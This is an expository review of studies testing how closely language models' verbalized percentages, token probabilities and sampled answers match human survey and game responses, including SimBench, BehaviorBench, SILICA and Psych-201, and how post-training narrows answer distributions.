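In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) treat token probabilities as a model's behaviour and verbalized distributions as its knowledge. They asked three open models to represent typical respondents from 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. In the table, an alignment score of 1 means a perfect match by Wasserstein distance. The second row scores only how close the model's most likely answer is to the most common human answer. Response entropy runs from 0 (one answer only) to 1 (an even spread).

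| Measure | Token probabilities | Verbalized | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 0.765–0.804 | 0.843–0.875 | – |
| Closeness of most likely answer | 0.748–0.813 | 0.765–0.809 | – |
| Response entropy | 0.17–0.51 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.766 |

Verbalized distributions score higher because their spread is closer to people's, but they are hardly better at identifying the most common answer. The most likely answer differed between the two distributions on 37 percent of questions. On those questions, a model could score well for a distribution whose most likely answer it wouldn't give at temperature 0.

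A model with little information about a country can also score well by giving a flat distribution. When the prompts named no country, the verbalized distributions of the model OLMo-3.1-32B matched Mongolia second best of all 66 places. Its training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but both its percentages and Mongolians' answers were spread nearly evenly over the options.

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions:

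D = w × (token probabilities) + (1 − w) × (verbalized distribution)

The weight on the token probabilities, w, is chosen to keep the mixture close to the verbalized distribution, with a penalty when the mixture's most likely answer differs from that of the token probabilities. Suppose the token probabilities are 90 percent A and 10 percent B, while the verbalized distribution is 40 percent A and 60 percent B. With w at 0.25, the mixture is 52.5 percent A, so A is the most likely answer, as it is in the token probabilities.

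Across six models and three datasets, the mixture agreed with the token probabilities on the leading answer 95.6 percent of the time, up from 71.6 percent for verbalized distributions, but the average total variation distance from people rose from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is therefore a compromise, not a better estimate of human opinion. It also doesn't describe how often the model gives each answer when sampled, which still depends on the token probabilities and the temperature. The disagreement between verbalized distributions and token probabilities is more useful to evaluators, and Liu and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the distance from people.

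### Correcting a model with human data

If a model's percentages are wrong in a consistent way, some human data may be enough to correct them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested this on 15 models and three surveys in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*. They fitted a regression that uses the share a model gives an option to predict the share of people who choose it. Where the model's shares are usually too high, the regression lowers them. They then rescaled the corrected shares to add up to 1 and tested them on new questions.

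The correction improved alignment in 94.8 percent of settings, and the average improvement over all settings was 16.3 percent. It also removed most of the difference between methods. When prompts named no group, the leading models from five families had an average alignment score of 64.0 out of 100 with five repeated samples, which rose to 84.6 after correction. With verbalized distributions, the average rose from 80.1 to 85.1. Between 1 and 10 human response distributions could be enough to fit the regression. For some groups, however, the correction made alignment worse.

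Some of this improvement may have little to do with the models. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 corrected scores for these prompts were exactly 80.3, even though they came from four models and three methods. Most likely, the regression gave no weight to the models' answers and assigned every option the same share, which becomes an even spread after rescaling. To see what a model contributes, an evaluator should compare its corrected score with the score obtainable from the same human data alone.

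### Changing the answer format

Merzlyakova and colleagues gave three small models the same 158 OpinionQA questions about gender as multiple-choice questions, as free-text questions, and as statements to rate on an agreement scale. Mistral's model was closest to people with multiple choice and free text but furthest from them with rating scales. Google's Gemma showed the reverse pattern.

The researchers attribute part of this reversal to how they turned ratings into distributions. Suppose a model rates option A five out of five, and B and C two out of five. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, those ratings become 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which convert to shares of 67, 17 and 17 percent. If people split 60/20/20, the distance is only 0.07. With multiple choice, the same model might always choose A, which would make the distance 0.40.

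Answer format also matters when there is a gold label. On BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes, Mistral's model was the most biased of the three in multiple choice but the least biased in free text. Models were more likely to avoid a definite answer in free text, so the lower bias score may not mean less reliance on stereotypes.

### Answering and predicting

A model can answer a question for itself or predict what people would answer. A model that does both perfectly has an accuracy of 1 and a distance of 0 from the human response distribution. The two standards conflict only when the evaluator scores the same answers on both.

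One model can be strong both at solving problems and at predicting people's answers. In *BehaviorBench*, Claude Opus 5 solved 95.2 percent of problems from an economics contest and had the best average rank for verbalized distributions. Its predictions were still well short of perfect, and they covered different items from the contest problems.

It is often unclear from a published score whether the model was answering for itself. In *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) asked models about characters' emotions and circumstances, took one answer at temperature 0 and compared it with the majority answer of about 20 people. The models were answering for themselves, even though the standard was human opinion.

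| Score | What the model has to do | Role |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | Choose the correct option | Answering |
| Gandhi and colleagues, agreement with the majority | Judge a character's situation | Answering |
| Merzlyakova and colleagues, distance from survey answers | Answer with no group named | Answering |
| Hu and colleagues, SimBench score | Predict a described group's answers | Predicting |
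| Meister and colleagues, distance with steering | Represent a named group | Predicting |
| Ahnert and colleagues, match to survey answers | Predict a described person's answer | Predicting |

Some comparisons change the model's role as well as the method. When Liu and colleagues name no group, their prompt for percentages still refers to "how humans may respond", while their prompt for a single letter asks only for a simulated answer. In the BehaviorBench game task, the sampling prompt gives the rules and asks for a first move, while the verbalized version asks about the population. Some of the large gap on that task may arise because models play differently from how they predict people will play.

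Some uses, such as simulating a pupil who makes realistic mistakes, require a model to behave like a person as well as make good predictions. Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state percentages and using a separate program to draw answers from them. If the program draws each answer independently, the simulated answers won't preserve how one person's answers relate to each other.

To answer well in some tasks, a model must predict what people will do. In the Beauty Contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would all choose 0, but a player who chooses 0 against ordinary people will usually lose. In BehaviorBench, the best models won 17 percent of their sessions against recorded human players.

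## Do accurate models also match the spread of human answers?

Models that know more usually predict the spread of people's answers better, but even the best models' predictions differ noticeably from it. The link between knowledge and prediction is strong when models state percentages and weaker when evaluators count sampled answers. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. In SimBench, models' scores correlate almost perfectly with their scores on a hard knowledge test, but in BehaviorBench, a model that gets most questions from an economics contest wrong ranks second out of 20 at matching human distributions.

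### How close the models come

Hu and colleagues built SimBench from 20 existing datasets, with participants from more than 130 countries. In some questions, people say what they would do in a dilemma or which statement describes them best. In others, they judge something, such as how funny a joke is, or answer a factual question. The researchers told each model which group to represent and compared its distribution of answers with the one recorded for that group. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 cases covering broad populations, and the other has 6,343 covering narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

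Of the 45 models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, best matched the spread of human answers, scoring 40.80 out of 100. A score of 0 means a model predicts that spread no better than assuming every option is equally popular, and ten models scored below 0.

Claude's average total variation distance from people was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for an even spread. The score doesn't determine whether a model's predictions are closer to the human answers or to an even spread, so Hu and colleagues can't infer from it that Claude's are still closer to an even spread. Suppose people split 70/30. Models that predict 82/18 and 58/42 are both 0.12 away from people, so both score 40 under the basic formula. But the first is 0.32 away from an even spread and the second is 0.08 away, so only the second is closer to an even spread than to people.

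Sampling error keeps models from scoring 100, especially on Choices13k, the dataset of choices between gambles, which averages only 17 responses per question. If the population were evenly divided, even a perfect prediction would typically differ from the proportions in a sample of that size by about 0.10. The problem is much smaller for OpinionQA, which has more than 5,000 responses per question.

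Larger models generally did better. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, a gain of roughly 16 to 18 points for each tenfold increase in size. But Google's Gemma 3 scored about the same with 12 billion parameters as with 27 billion.

More reasoning before answering made little difference. In the table, Claude and o4-mini used their built-in reasoning, while the other two models followed an instruction to think step by step.

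| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |

Reasoning raised Claude's score on the Choices13k gambles from 5.5 to 15.8, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 10.8 where V3 scored −18.0. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes the predictions too rational, since people often rely on rules of thumb, but these results suggest otherwise. On dilemmas from the Moral Machine website, however, reasoning lowered Claude's score from −38.2 to −56.7, and R1 did worse than V3. The average changes are small even though these individual changes are larger and go in both directions.

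### What models predict well and badly

The five leading models had broadly similar strengths. The table gives the range of their scores on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| US opinion surveys (OpinionQA) | 59 | 67 |
| Factual questions (WisdomOfCrowds) | 51 | 57 |
| General knowledge test | 44 | 58 |
| Sentence meaning, 100 answers per item | 36 | 46 |
| Choices between gambles | −18 | 16 |
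| Ratings of jokes | −25 | −8 |
| Machiavellian attitudes | −33 | −9 |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | −57 | −11 |

The factual datasets give the most direct evidence of how accuracy relates to matching human responses, because their questions have right answers that many people miss. Models predicted fairly well how often people would choose each option, including the wrong ones. A model that can answer a question correctly can evidently still predict people's mistakes on it.

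The low scores are harder to explain. Hu and colleagues suggest that models are better at reproducing what people say about themselves than what they choose to do, which fits the results on gambles and moral dilemmas. They attribute the failures on Machiavellian attitudes and jokes to training that discourages models from expressing unpleasant views. GPT-4.1 breaks the general pattern on one dataset, a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, where it scored 61.9 and the other four models scored between 25 and 29.

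The answers of narrower groups were harder to predict. Claude's score fell by 3.1 points when the prompt named a group instead of the general population. The average drop across the five models was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. The researchers picked questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

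### Does knowledge predict a better match?

To see what else good predictors of human answers are good at, Hu and colleagues compared SimBench scores with results on five other tests.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with SimBench |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 0.86 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences | 0.71 |
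| OTIS AIME | Contest mathematics | 0.48 |

They conclude that predicting people depends more on broad knowledge than on a narrow skill such as contest mathematics. That is plausible, since someone who knows a lot about a country will probably make better guesses about its people's opinions. But the correlations come from only eight models, so the usual 95 percent intervals are wide: 0.69 to 0.99 for the knowledge correlation of 0.94, and −0.34 to 0.88 for the mathematics correlation of 0.48. The link with knowledge is therefore unlikely to be a sampling accident, but eight models are too few to show that the link with mathematics is weaker.

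Three of the eight models are versions of Llama 3.1 that differ mainly in size, so size alone could account for part of the correlation. All eight are general-purpose, post-trained models that generated percentages, so the correlation may not hold for base models or for models trained specifically to imitate people.

### Consensus and disagreement

An average score can hide whether a model does well on questions where people agree or on those where they disagree. Hu and colleagues therefore compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions on questions sorted by response entropy, from 0 (one answer only) to 1 (an even spread). Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agree. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which the base models did better. On a yes/no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds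 to a split of about 76 to 24, so the 70/30 item used earlier would fall in the range where post-training lowered the score.

The correlation between entropy and the benefit of post-training was −0.942, but it was based on averages over bins of questions with similar entropy. Averaging removes most of the variation within each bin, so even a weak relationship can look nearly linear. Individual questions varied far more. In a regression on 207,837 individual predictions, human entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17 percent of the variation in distance.

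The comparison between base and post-trained models is also imperfect because base models supplied token probabilities and post-trained models supplied percentages. An even spread gets closer to people's answers as people become more divided, so part of the base models' advantage on divisive questions may come from spreading their answers widely, whether or not they correctly predict which options people prefer.

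Hu and colleagues separated the benefits of post-training from its drawbacks using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, in this case the entropy of the model's predictions. In separate regressions, they estimated that post-training lowers this entropy by 0.11 and that each unit of entropy adds 15.60 points. Multiplying the unrounded estimates gives a loss of 1.74 points from narrower predictions. The remaining effect of post-training was a gain of 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72.

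The researchers attribute the gain of 6.46 mainly to better instruction-following. Some of it may instead come from asking for percentages, because only the post-trained models answered that way. The estimates also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the entropy of a model's predictions and its score.

### Newer models in BehaviorBench

Huang and colleagues tested 20 models in BehaviorBench, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in July 2026. Nine of BehaviorBench's 12 tasks use economic games and a personality survey to compare the distributions of model and human responses. The other three test whether a model can win a game, complete a summary of a research paper, and solve problems from the International Economics Olympiad.

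Even the best distance on each task was, on average, 4.6 times the noise floor, but this ratio varied widely across tasks.

| What the model predicts | Best distance as a multiple of the noise floor |
|---|---|
| Survey answers (three tasks) | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Personality scores and age (three tasks) | 4.0 to 5.5 |
| Moves in economic games (three tasks) | 4.6 to 9.4 |

The best models were within a factor of two of the floor for survey answers but much further from it for games, where a person has to choose an action. SimBench shows a similar contrast between opinions and choices, although it uses different models and questions.

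BehaviorBench ranks models separately on matching distributions and on predicting individuals. The table also shows each model's share of correct answers in the economics contest. The spread is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, averaged over the nine tasks.

| Model | Rank, distributions | Rank, individuals | Spread | Contest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
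| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 95.6% |
| Centaur-70B | 2 | 18 | 0.93 | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 3 | 0.54 | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 4 | 0.63 | 94.8% |

The leading general-purpose models reproduced only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human standard deviation. Centaur, which was trained on choices from psychology experiments, reproduced 0.93, but its average answer was less accurate. Its mean was 0.38 human standard deviations away from people's, compared with 0.26 for Claude Opus 5.

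Centaur's results show that a model can match human distributions relatively well without being good at solving problems. It got 37.7 percent of the contest questions right, compared with about 25 percent for guessing among four options. But a model can also be good at both, since Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human distributions best and tied for the highest contest score.

### Predicting a person and being right

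BehaviorBench's "individual-level" accuracy mostly measures whether a prediction matches what a particular person answered. If someone disagrees with the statement "I am always prepared", the correct prediction is that they disagree, even if they are well prepared. Only the economics contest scores answers against gold labels.

Predicting an individual's answers is difficult. Given only a person's demographics, the best model correctly predicted 32.4 percent of answers on a five-point scale. With the person's answers to 49 other questions, the best result was 49.0 percent.

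Predicting each person's answer accurately can conflict with matching the group's spread of answers. Suppose a prompt describes 100 people in the same words, and their answers split 70/30. A model that predicts the majority answer for everyone gets 70 right, while a model that assigns answers at random in the same proportions gets only 58 right on average. A model can match the split without losing accuracy only if it has information that helps it tell the people apart.

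The same conflict arises with numerical answers. If a model's guesses minimize expected squared error for each person, they vary less than people's answers do, because the model can't predict every difference between people. If those guesses explain 36 percent of the variance in the answers, their standard deviation will be 0.6 times that of the answers. Some of the narrow spread in BehaviorBench could therefore come from sensible guesses about individuals, even if the model accurately represents how varied the population is. This can't be the whole explanation, because models also matched people poorly on a game task that gave them no information about the player.

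Training on human behaviour can improve a model's predictions of both response distributions and individual responses. Huang and colleagues trained two open models on about 650,000 examples from games, surveys and research papers, with no overlap with the test data. Performance improved by 46 to 63 percent on distributions, but by only 4 to 12 percent on individuals. They suggest that a group's overall pattern is easier to learn than the differences between its members.

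### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The benchmarks seem to contradict each other because they compare different things. SimBench correlates models' knowledge of correct answers with how well they predict response distributions, while BehaviorBench mainly contrasts predicting individuals with matching groups. A model may know a great deal and still be bad at guessing what one person will do, or guess the same answer for everyone.

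The choice of models matters too. The eight behind SimBench's correlation don't include Centaur, which Hu and colleagues tested separately. Centaur scored 8.54, ranking 28th of 45. It did better than the base version of Llama 3.1 it was built from (1.21), but worse than the post-trained version (16.56). Centaur's high rank in BehaviorBench therefore doesn't carry over to SimBench's broader mix of questions.

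Some of that difference comes from the tasks. SimBench uses single questions and excludes the MobLab collection of economic games, partly because it had too few questions. BehaviorBench draws heavily on this collection and often gives the model a player's earlier moves. A model trained on psychology experiments might do better on BehaviorBench than on African or Latin American opinion surveys.

How the researchers obtained the distributions probably matters even more. For general-purpose models, SimBench uses percentages the models stated, while BehaviorBench's main ranking uses sampled answers. When Huang and colleagues also asked 17 of their models for percentages, the ranking based on percentages had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ranking based on sampled answers, and Centaur came last in the percentage ranking.

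In their published scores for these 17 models, gold-label contest accuracy has a rank correlation of about 0.83 with performance on verbalized distributions, but only 0.47 with performance on sampled ones. Without Centaur, the correlation for sampled answers rises to about 0.72. The two benchmarks largely agree when the kind of accuracy and the way of obtaining distributions are the same.

This agreement doesn't show that knowledge itself improves the match, because newer and larger models tend to do better on both measures and the contest has only 124 questions on one subject. A better test would compare models of similar size and age that differ in what they know. For now, high accuracy is a reasonable basis for expecting good percentages from a general-purpose model, but a weaker one for expecting its sampled answers to vary as people's do.

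### Opinion surveys and other recent tests

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked eight models for answer percentages on 144 World Values Survey questions and compared them with human answers from 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment, 0.862, where 1 is a perfect match by Wasserstein distance. On a five-point scale, its answers would have to move about half a step on average to match the human distribution. Older models such as GPT-4 were close behind, although GPT-5 ranks far above GPT-4 on the capability scale described earlier.

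A better model can score only a little higher on these averages, because the prompts named no country and each model gave one set of percentages for all 66 places. When the prompt asked for the views of people in China, GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895, while GPT-4's rose only from 0.815 to 0.825. For Germany, both models improved by about 0.03.

The match was uneven across countries. When the prompt named no country, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and Chile, but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. A high score isn't always evidence that a model reflects a country's particular views. For example, the average of people's answers across all countries matched Chilean answers better than DeepSeek-R1 did. Writing the prompt in a country's own language usually improved the match. Across the eight models, switching from English to Chinese raised the average score for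 China from 0.812 to 0.837.

Religion is a recurrent weak point for language models. In their Asian survey data, Shankar and colleagues found that models generally reflected opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. SimBench's leading models also did worst with groups defined by religious practice. Shankar and colleagues read token probabilities, while the SimBench models stated percentages, so the weakness is unlikely to come only from how researchers obtained the answers.

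More capable models don't simulate people better on every subject. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports 30 tests of how well 12 models simulate people's attitudes and behaviour around security and privacy. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same family. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 60.96, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.36. GPT-5 scored about the same with extended reasoning (59.07) as without it (60.02). However, overall differences between models were small.

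Specialised training can also make up for a model's smaller size. *MIMESIS* (2026) introduces a model with 9 billion parameters that scored 65.7 on the SOUL-Index, a collection of 23 datasets covering conversation, role play and social simulation. Claude Opus 5 scored 64.9. The specialised model's largest advantage was in simulating conversations. Huang and colleagues classify the SOUL-Index as a test of individual predictions, so a high score doesn't show that a model reproduces the spread of answers in a population.

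### When answers depend on other people

Most of these tests collect one answer at a time, but people's choices often depend on what others have just done. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a set of five kinds of interaction for groups of models. In a public goods game, four players receive 20 points in each round and decide how much to put in a shared pool. Each point in the pool returns 0.4 points to every player, so contributing raises the group's total but lowers the contributor's own. People typically contribute about half their points at first and less as the game goes on.

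Bin Tareaf tested 12 open models and counted a model as matching people only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between them fell within a margin set in advance. For the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, the target was a range of human cooperation rates.

| Behaviour | Human result | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the first round | 0.50 of the points | 8 of 11 |
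| Contribution in the last round | 0.15 of the points | 0 of 11 |
| Offer when the other player can refuse | 0.40 of the total | 1 of 12 |
| Gift when the other player has no say | 0.28 of the total | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.20 to 0.50 of choices | 0 of 12 |

Only one model reduced its contributions over the ten rounds, and most contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple program that cooperates if others cooperate reduced its contributions from 0.48 to 0.07, much as people do, so reproducing the human decline doesn't require a language model.

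Most of these comparisons use averages. Qwen3-14B gave half its points in every run, so it counts as a match for the first round whether or not real players vary. SILICA compares whole distributions for one other game, in which each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one fewer than the other player. Qwen3-32B came closest to people, with a scaled Wasserstein distance of 0.06. Most of the other models had distances between 0.17 and 0.64.

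Small changes in how a game was presented could also affect the result. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 58 percentage points. Most such changes had no significant effect, but this one shows that a model that matches human answers in one version of a game may not match them in an equivalent version.

SILICA covers only small open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card, so it doesn't show how the strongest models would behave. Two other studies suggest that the problem also occurs outside its games. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents can reproduce how cooperation develops in a group without behaving like its individual members. *A Computational Framework for Evaluating Human-likeness in LLMs' Open-ended Human Behaviors* finds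 a significant gap between the best model tested and real users in online shopping, open-ended questions and movement around cities.

One of SILICA's games also shows that a model can reason well without behaving like people. A player can accept an offer or reject it and get 40 points instead, so the player should reject anything lower. Of the 12 models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model with reasoning training, consistently rejected these low offers. In the ordinary version of the game, the same model offered other players an average of 20 percent of the points, half of what people typically offer.

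## Does training a model as an assistant make its answers less like people's?

Training a model as an assistant usually makes its answers less like people's, if researchers score the model's own answers. Post-training makes those answers less varied and, in most studies, slightly worse at predicting what people chose. If researchers instead ask what percentage of people would choose each answer, large post-trained models often come closer to the human results than their base models do. This difference in method explains most, but not all, of the conflict between published results.

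### How rewards narrow a model's answers

A base model learns to predict text that many people wrote. Its log loss is very high when it gives a tiny probability to something people write, so training pushes it to spread probability over both common and unusual continuations.

Post-training often includes a stage in which the model writes answers and gets a numerical reward for each. The reward may come from a program that checks answers or from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximizes

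Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here R(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ is the base model's distribution, and β is the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from π₀.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution. Adding a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) keeps the total probability at 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

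R(y) − β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the base model is split 70/30 between answers A and B, the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and β is 0.25. The factor for A is exp(1/0.25) = 54.6, and the factor for B is 1. The weights are 0.70 × 54.6 = 38.2 for A and 0.30 for B, which normalize to 99.2 and 0.8 percent. If people are also split 70/30, training raises the total variation distance between the model's answers and theirs from 0 to 0.29.

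| Penalty β | Share answering A if A earns the reward | Share answering A if B earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 24% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 4% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If training rewards the answer a model already gives most often, the model gives it even more often. Rewarding a less common answer changes which one is most common, as might happen if most people make a mistake and the reward goes to the correct answer.

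If both answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the 70/30 split unchanged. Real training can still narrow it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that models often settle on a few answers even when others earn nearly or exactly as much. This can happen without a penalty. For example, a model answers A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent, and A and B earn 1 while C earns 0. The average reward is 0.7. Each training step changes an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average, which is +0.15 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.21 for C. A's lead over B grows only because the model already gave A more often.

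*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the narrowing in very small models rewarded only for valid outputs. Across eight random starting points, the share of valid outputs rose from between 25 and 42 percent to nearly 100 percent, while the entropy of the outputs fell towards zero. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps declining without a penalty for drift, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

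Post-training also includes a supervised stage, in which the model imitates sample answers, so the reward formula can't account for every change.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

The broadest comparison of base and post-trained models uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments in which 208,021 participants gave about 25.9 million responses. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, with the instructions, the material shown and every response. In one, the participant is meant to press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. The participant correctly presses R for "bunkpunk" but wrongly presses it for "seaplane".

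The researchers ran each model through transcripts from participants they had set aside for testing. They scored the models by the average negative log-likelihood of the keys or words those participants chose. A model that assigns a very high probability to "seaplane" being a word therefore scores badly when a participant answered that it isn't. The most human-like model was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with an average of 1.557. With natural logarithms, that is equivalent to giving every recorded response a probability of about 21 percent.

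Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families were worse at predicting people's responses than their base versions in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period, so newer assistants aren't necessarily worse in absolute terms.

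These effects are small, since by a common convention even a d of 0.2 counts as small. If two models' losses followed bell curves 0.11 standard deviations apart, the curves would overlap by about 96 percent. But a small d can reflect a consistent difference. If post-training added 0.05 to the loss for every participant, and losses varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.5, d would be only 0.1 even though the base model predicted every participant better. The near-unanimous direction of the results is therefore stronger evidence than their size. Someone choosing a model to stand in for people would probably gain little on average by switching to the base version, but might gain more in reasoning and language experiments, where the gaps were largest.

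#### Is it only that the answers are sharper?

The obvious explanation for the gap is that post-trained models put too much probability on one answer, which log loss penalizes heavily. If people split 70/30, a model that matches that split has an expected loss of 0.88 bits, while the 99.2/0.8 model has an expected loss of 2.11 bits. Both models give the same answer the highest probability, so always picking that answer would correctly predict 70 percent of individual choices in either case.

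On experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues measured how often each model's most probable answer was the one the person gave. If post-training only sharpened the answers, this accuracy would stay the same. It fell, so post-training must also change which answer is most probable in some models. That fits the large gap on reasoning experiments, where people often rely on rules of thumb and post-training rewards correct answers. The drop in accuracy doesn't show how much of the gap comes from sharper answers and how much from different ones.

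The prompt's format doesn't explain the gap either. The main tests used plain transcripts, which could have put models trained for chat at a disadvantage, but the assistants did even worse when the transcripts were in their usual chat formats.

#### Personal details made almost no difference

Binz and colleagues tested whether describing a person to a model improves its predictions. Before each transcript, they added an interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where available. The effect was close to zero, with d between −0.02 and 0.02. It was just as weak in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

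This is good evidence that such details won't make predictions about individuals much better. It is weaker evidence about groups, since a detail can shift the average answer in the right direction while barely helping to predict any one person. The transcripts also contain the participant's earlier responses, which may already reveal most of what the details would add.

### Bargaining, bluffing and lotteries

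Experiments with games suggest that the effect of post-training depends on the situation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions. In a bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In a persuasion game, a buyer decides over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale. The other games were price negotiations and ten-round versions of two classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

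The researchers gave each model the game so far, read its probabilities for the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", and correlated those probabilities with what people did. They dropped a pair of models from a game if either model assigned less than 80 percent of its probability to the decision words, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This left 235 comparisons.

| Game | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
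|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

Base models also won about five times as often as they lost when both models in a pair received the same prompt, whether in plain text or the assistant's chat format. Many pairs belong to the same family, so the comparisons are not independent and the p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ overstates the certainty. But the result doesn't depend on one family. Without Qwen, which supplies 97 of the comparisons, base models won 131 and lost 7.

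The result reversed when people made a single decision. In 2,416 one-shot games, post-trained models better predicted the share of people choosing each option in 57 of 71 pairs. They also predicted better in 62 of 90 comparisons on 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a 60 percent chance of 10 dollars and otherwise 2 dollars, against an 80 percent chance of 7 dollars and otherwise 1 dollar. Even in the longer games, post-trained models were slightly better at predicting the opening round.

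| Game | Round 1, base to post-trained | Later rounds, base to post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Persuasion | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict how people ought to behave. This improves their predictions when people follow the norm and worsens them when people bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models.

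This explanation combines two kinds of norm that can conflict. Shapira and colleagues say that human raters reward cooperative and fair answers, but a Nash equilibrium is a standard for self-interested play. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to betray the other player, which a rater looking for fairness would be unlikely to approve. Post-trained models nevertheless won 57 of 71 comparisons on games of that type.

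Another possibility is that post-trained models make worse use of a particular person's earlier behavior. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models struggle to adapt to examples in the prompt. That would explain why the base models' advantage appears only after the first round, and it could also contribute to the gap on Psych-201's long transcripts. Testing models on one-shot choices in which most people break a norm would help separate the two explanations, because the models would have no history to use.

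### Why SimBench seems to disagree

In SimBench, large post-trained models predict human answers better than their base versions, but small ones do not. The post-trained model scores higher in seven of the eight base and post-trained pairs with at least 12 billion parameters, and in none of the five smaller pairs. Post-training raises the score of Qwen2.5-72B by 14 points and lowers that of Qwen2.5-3B by 21.

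The models in each pair differ in how their answers were measured as well as in training. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for the base models but stated percentages for the post-trained ones. When they used token probabilities for some of the post-trained models too, all of those models did much worse, and many scored far below zero. The benchmark therefore can't isolate what post-training does to a model's own answers.

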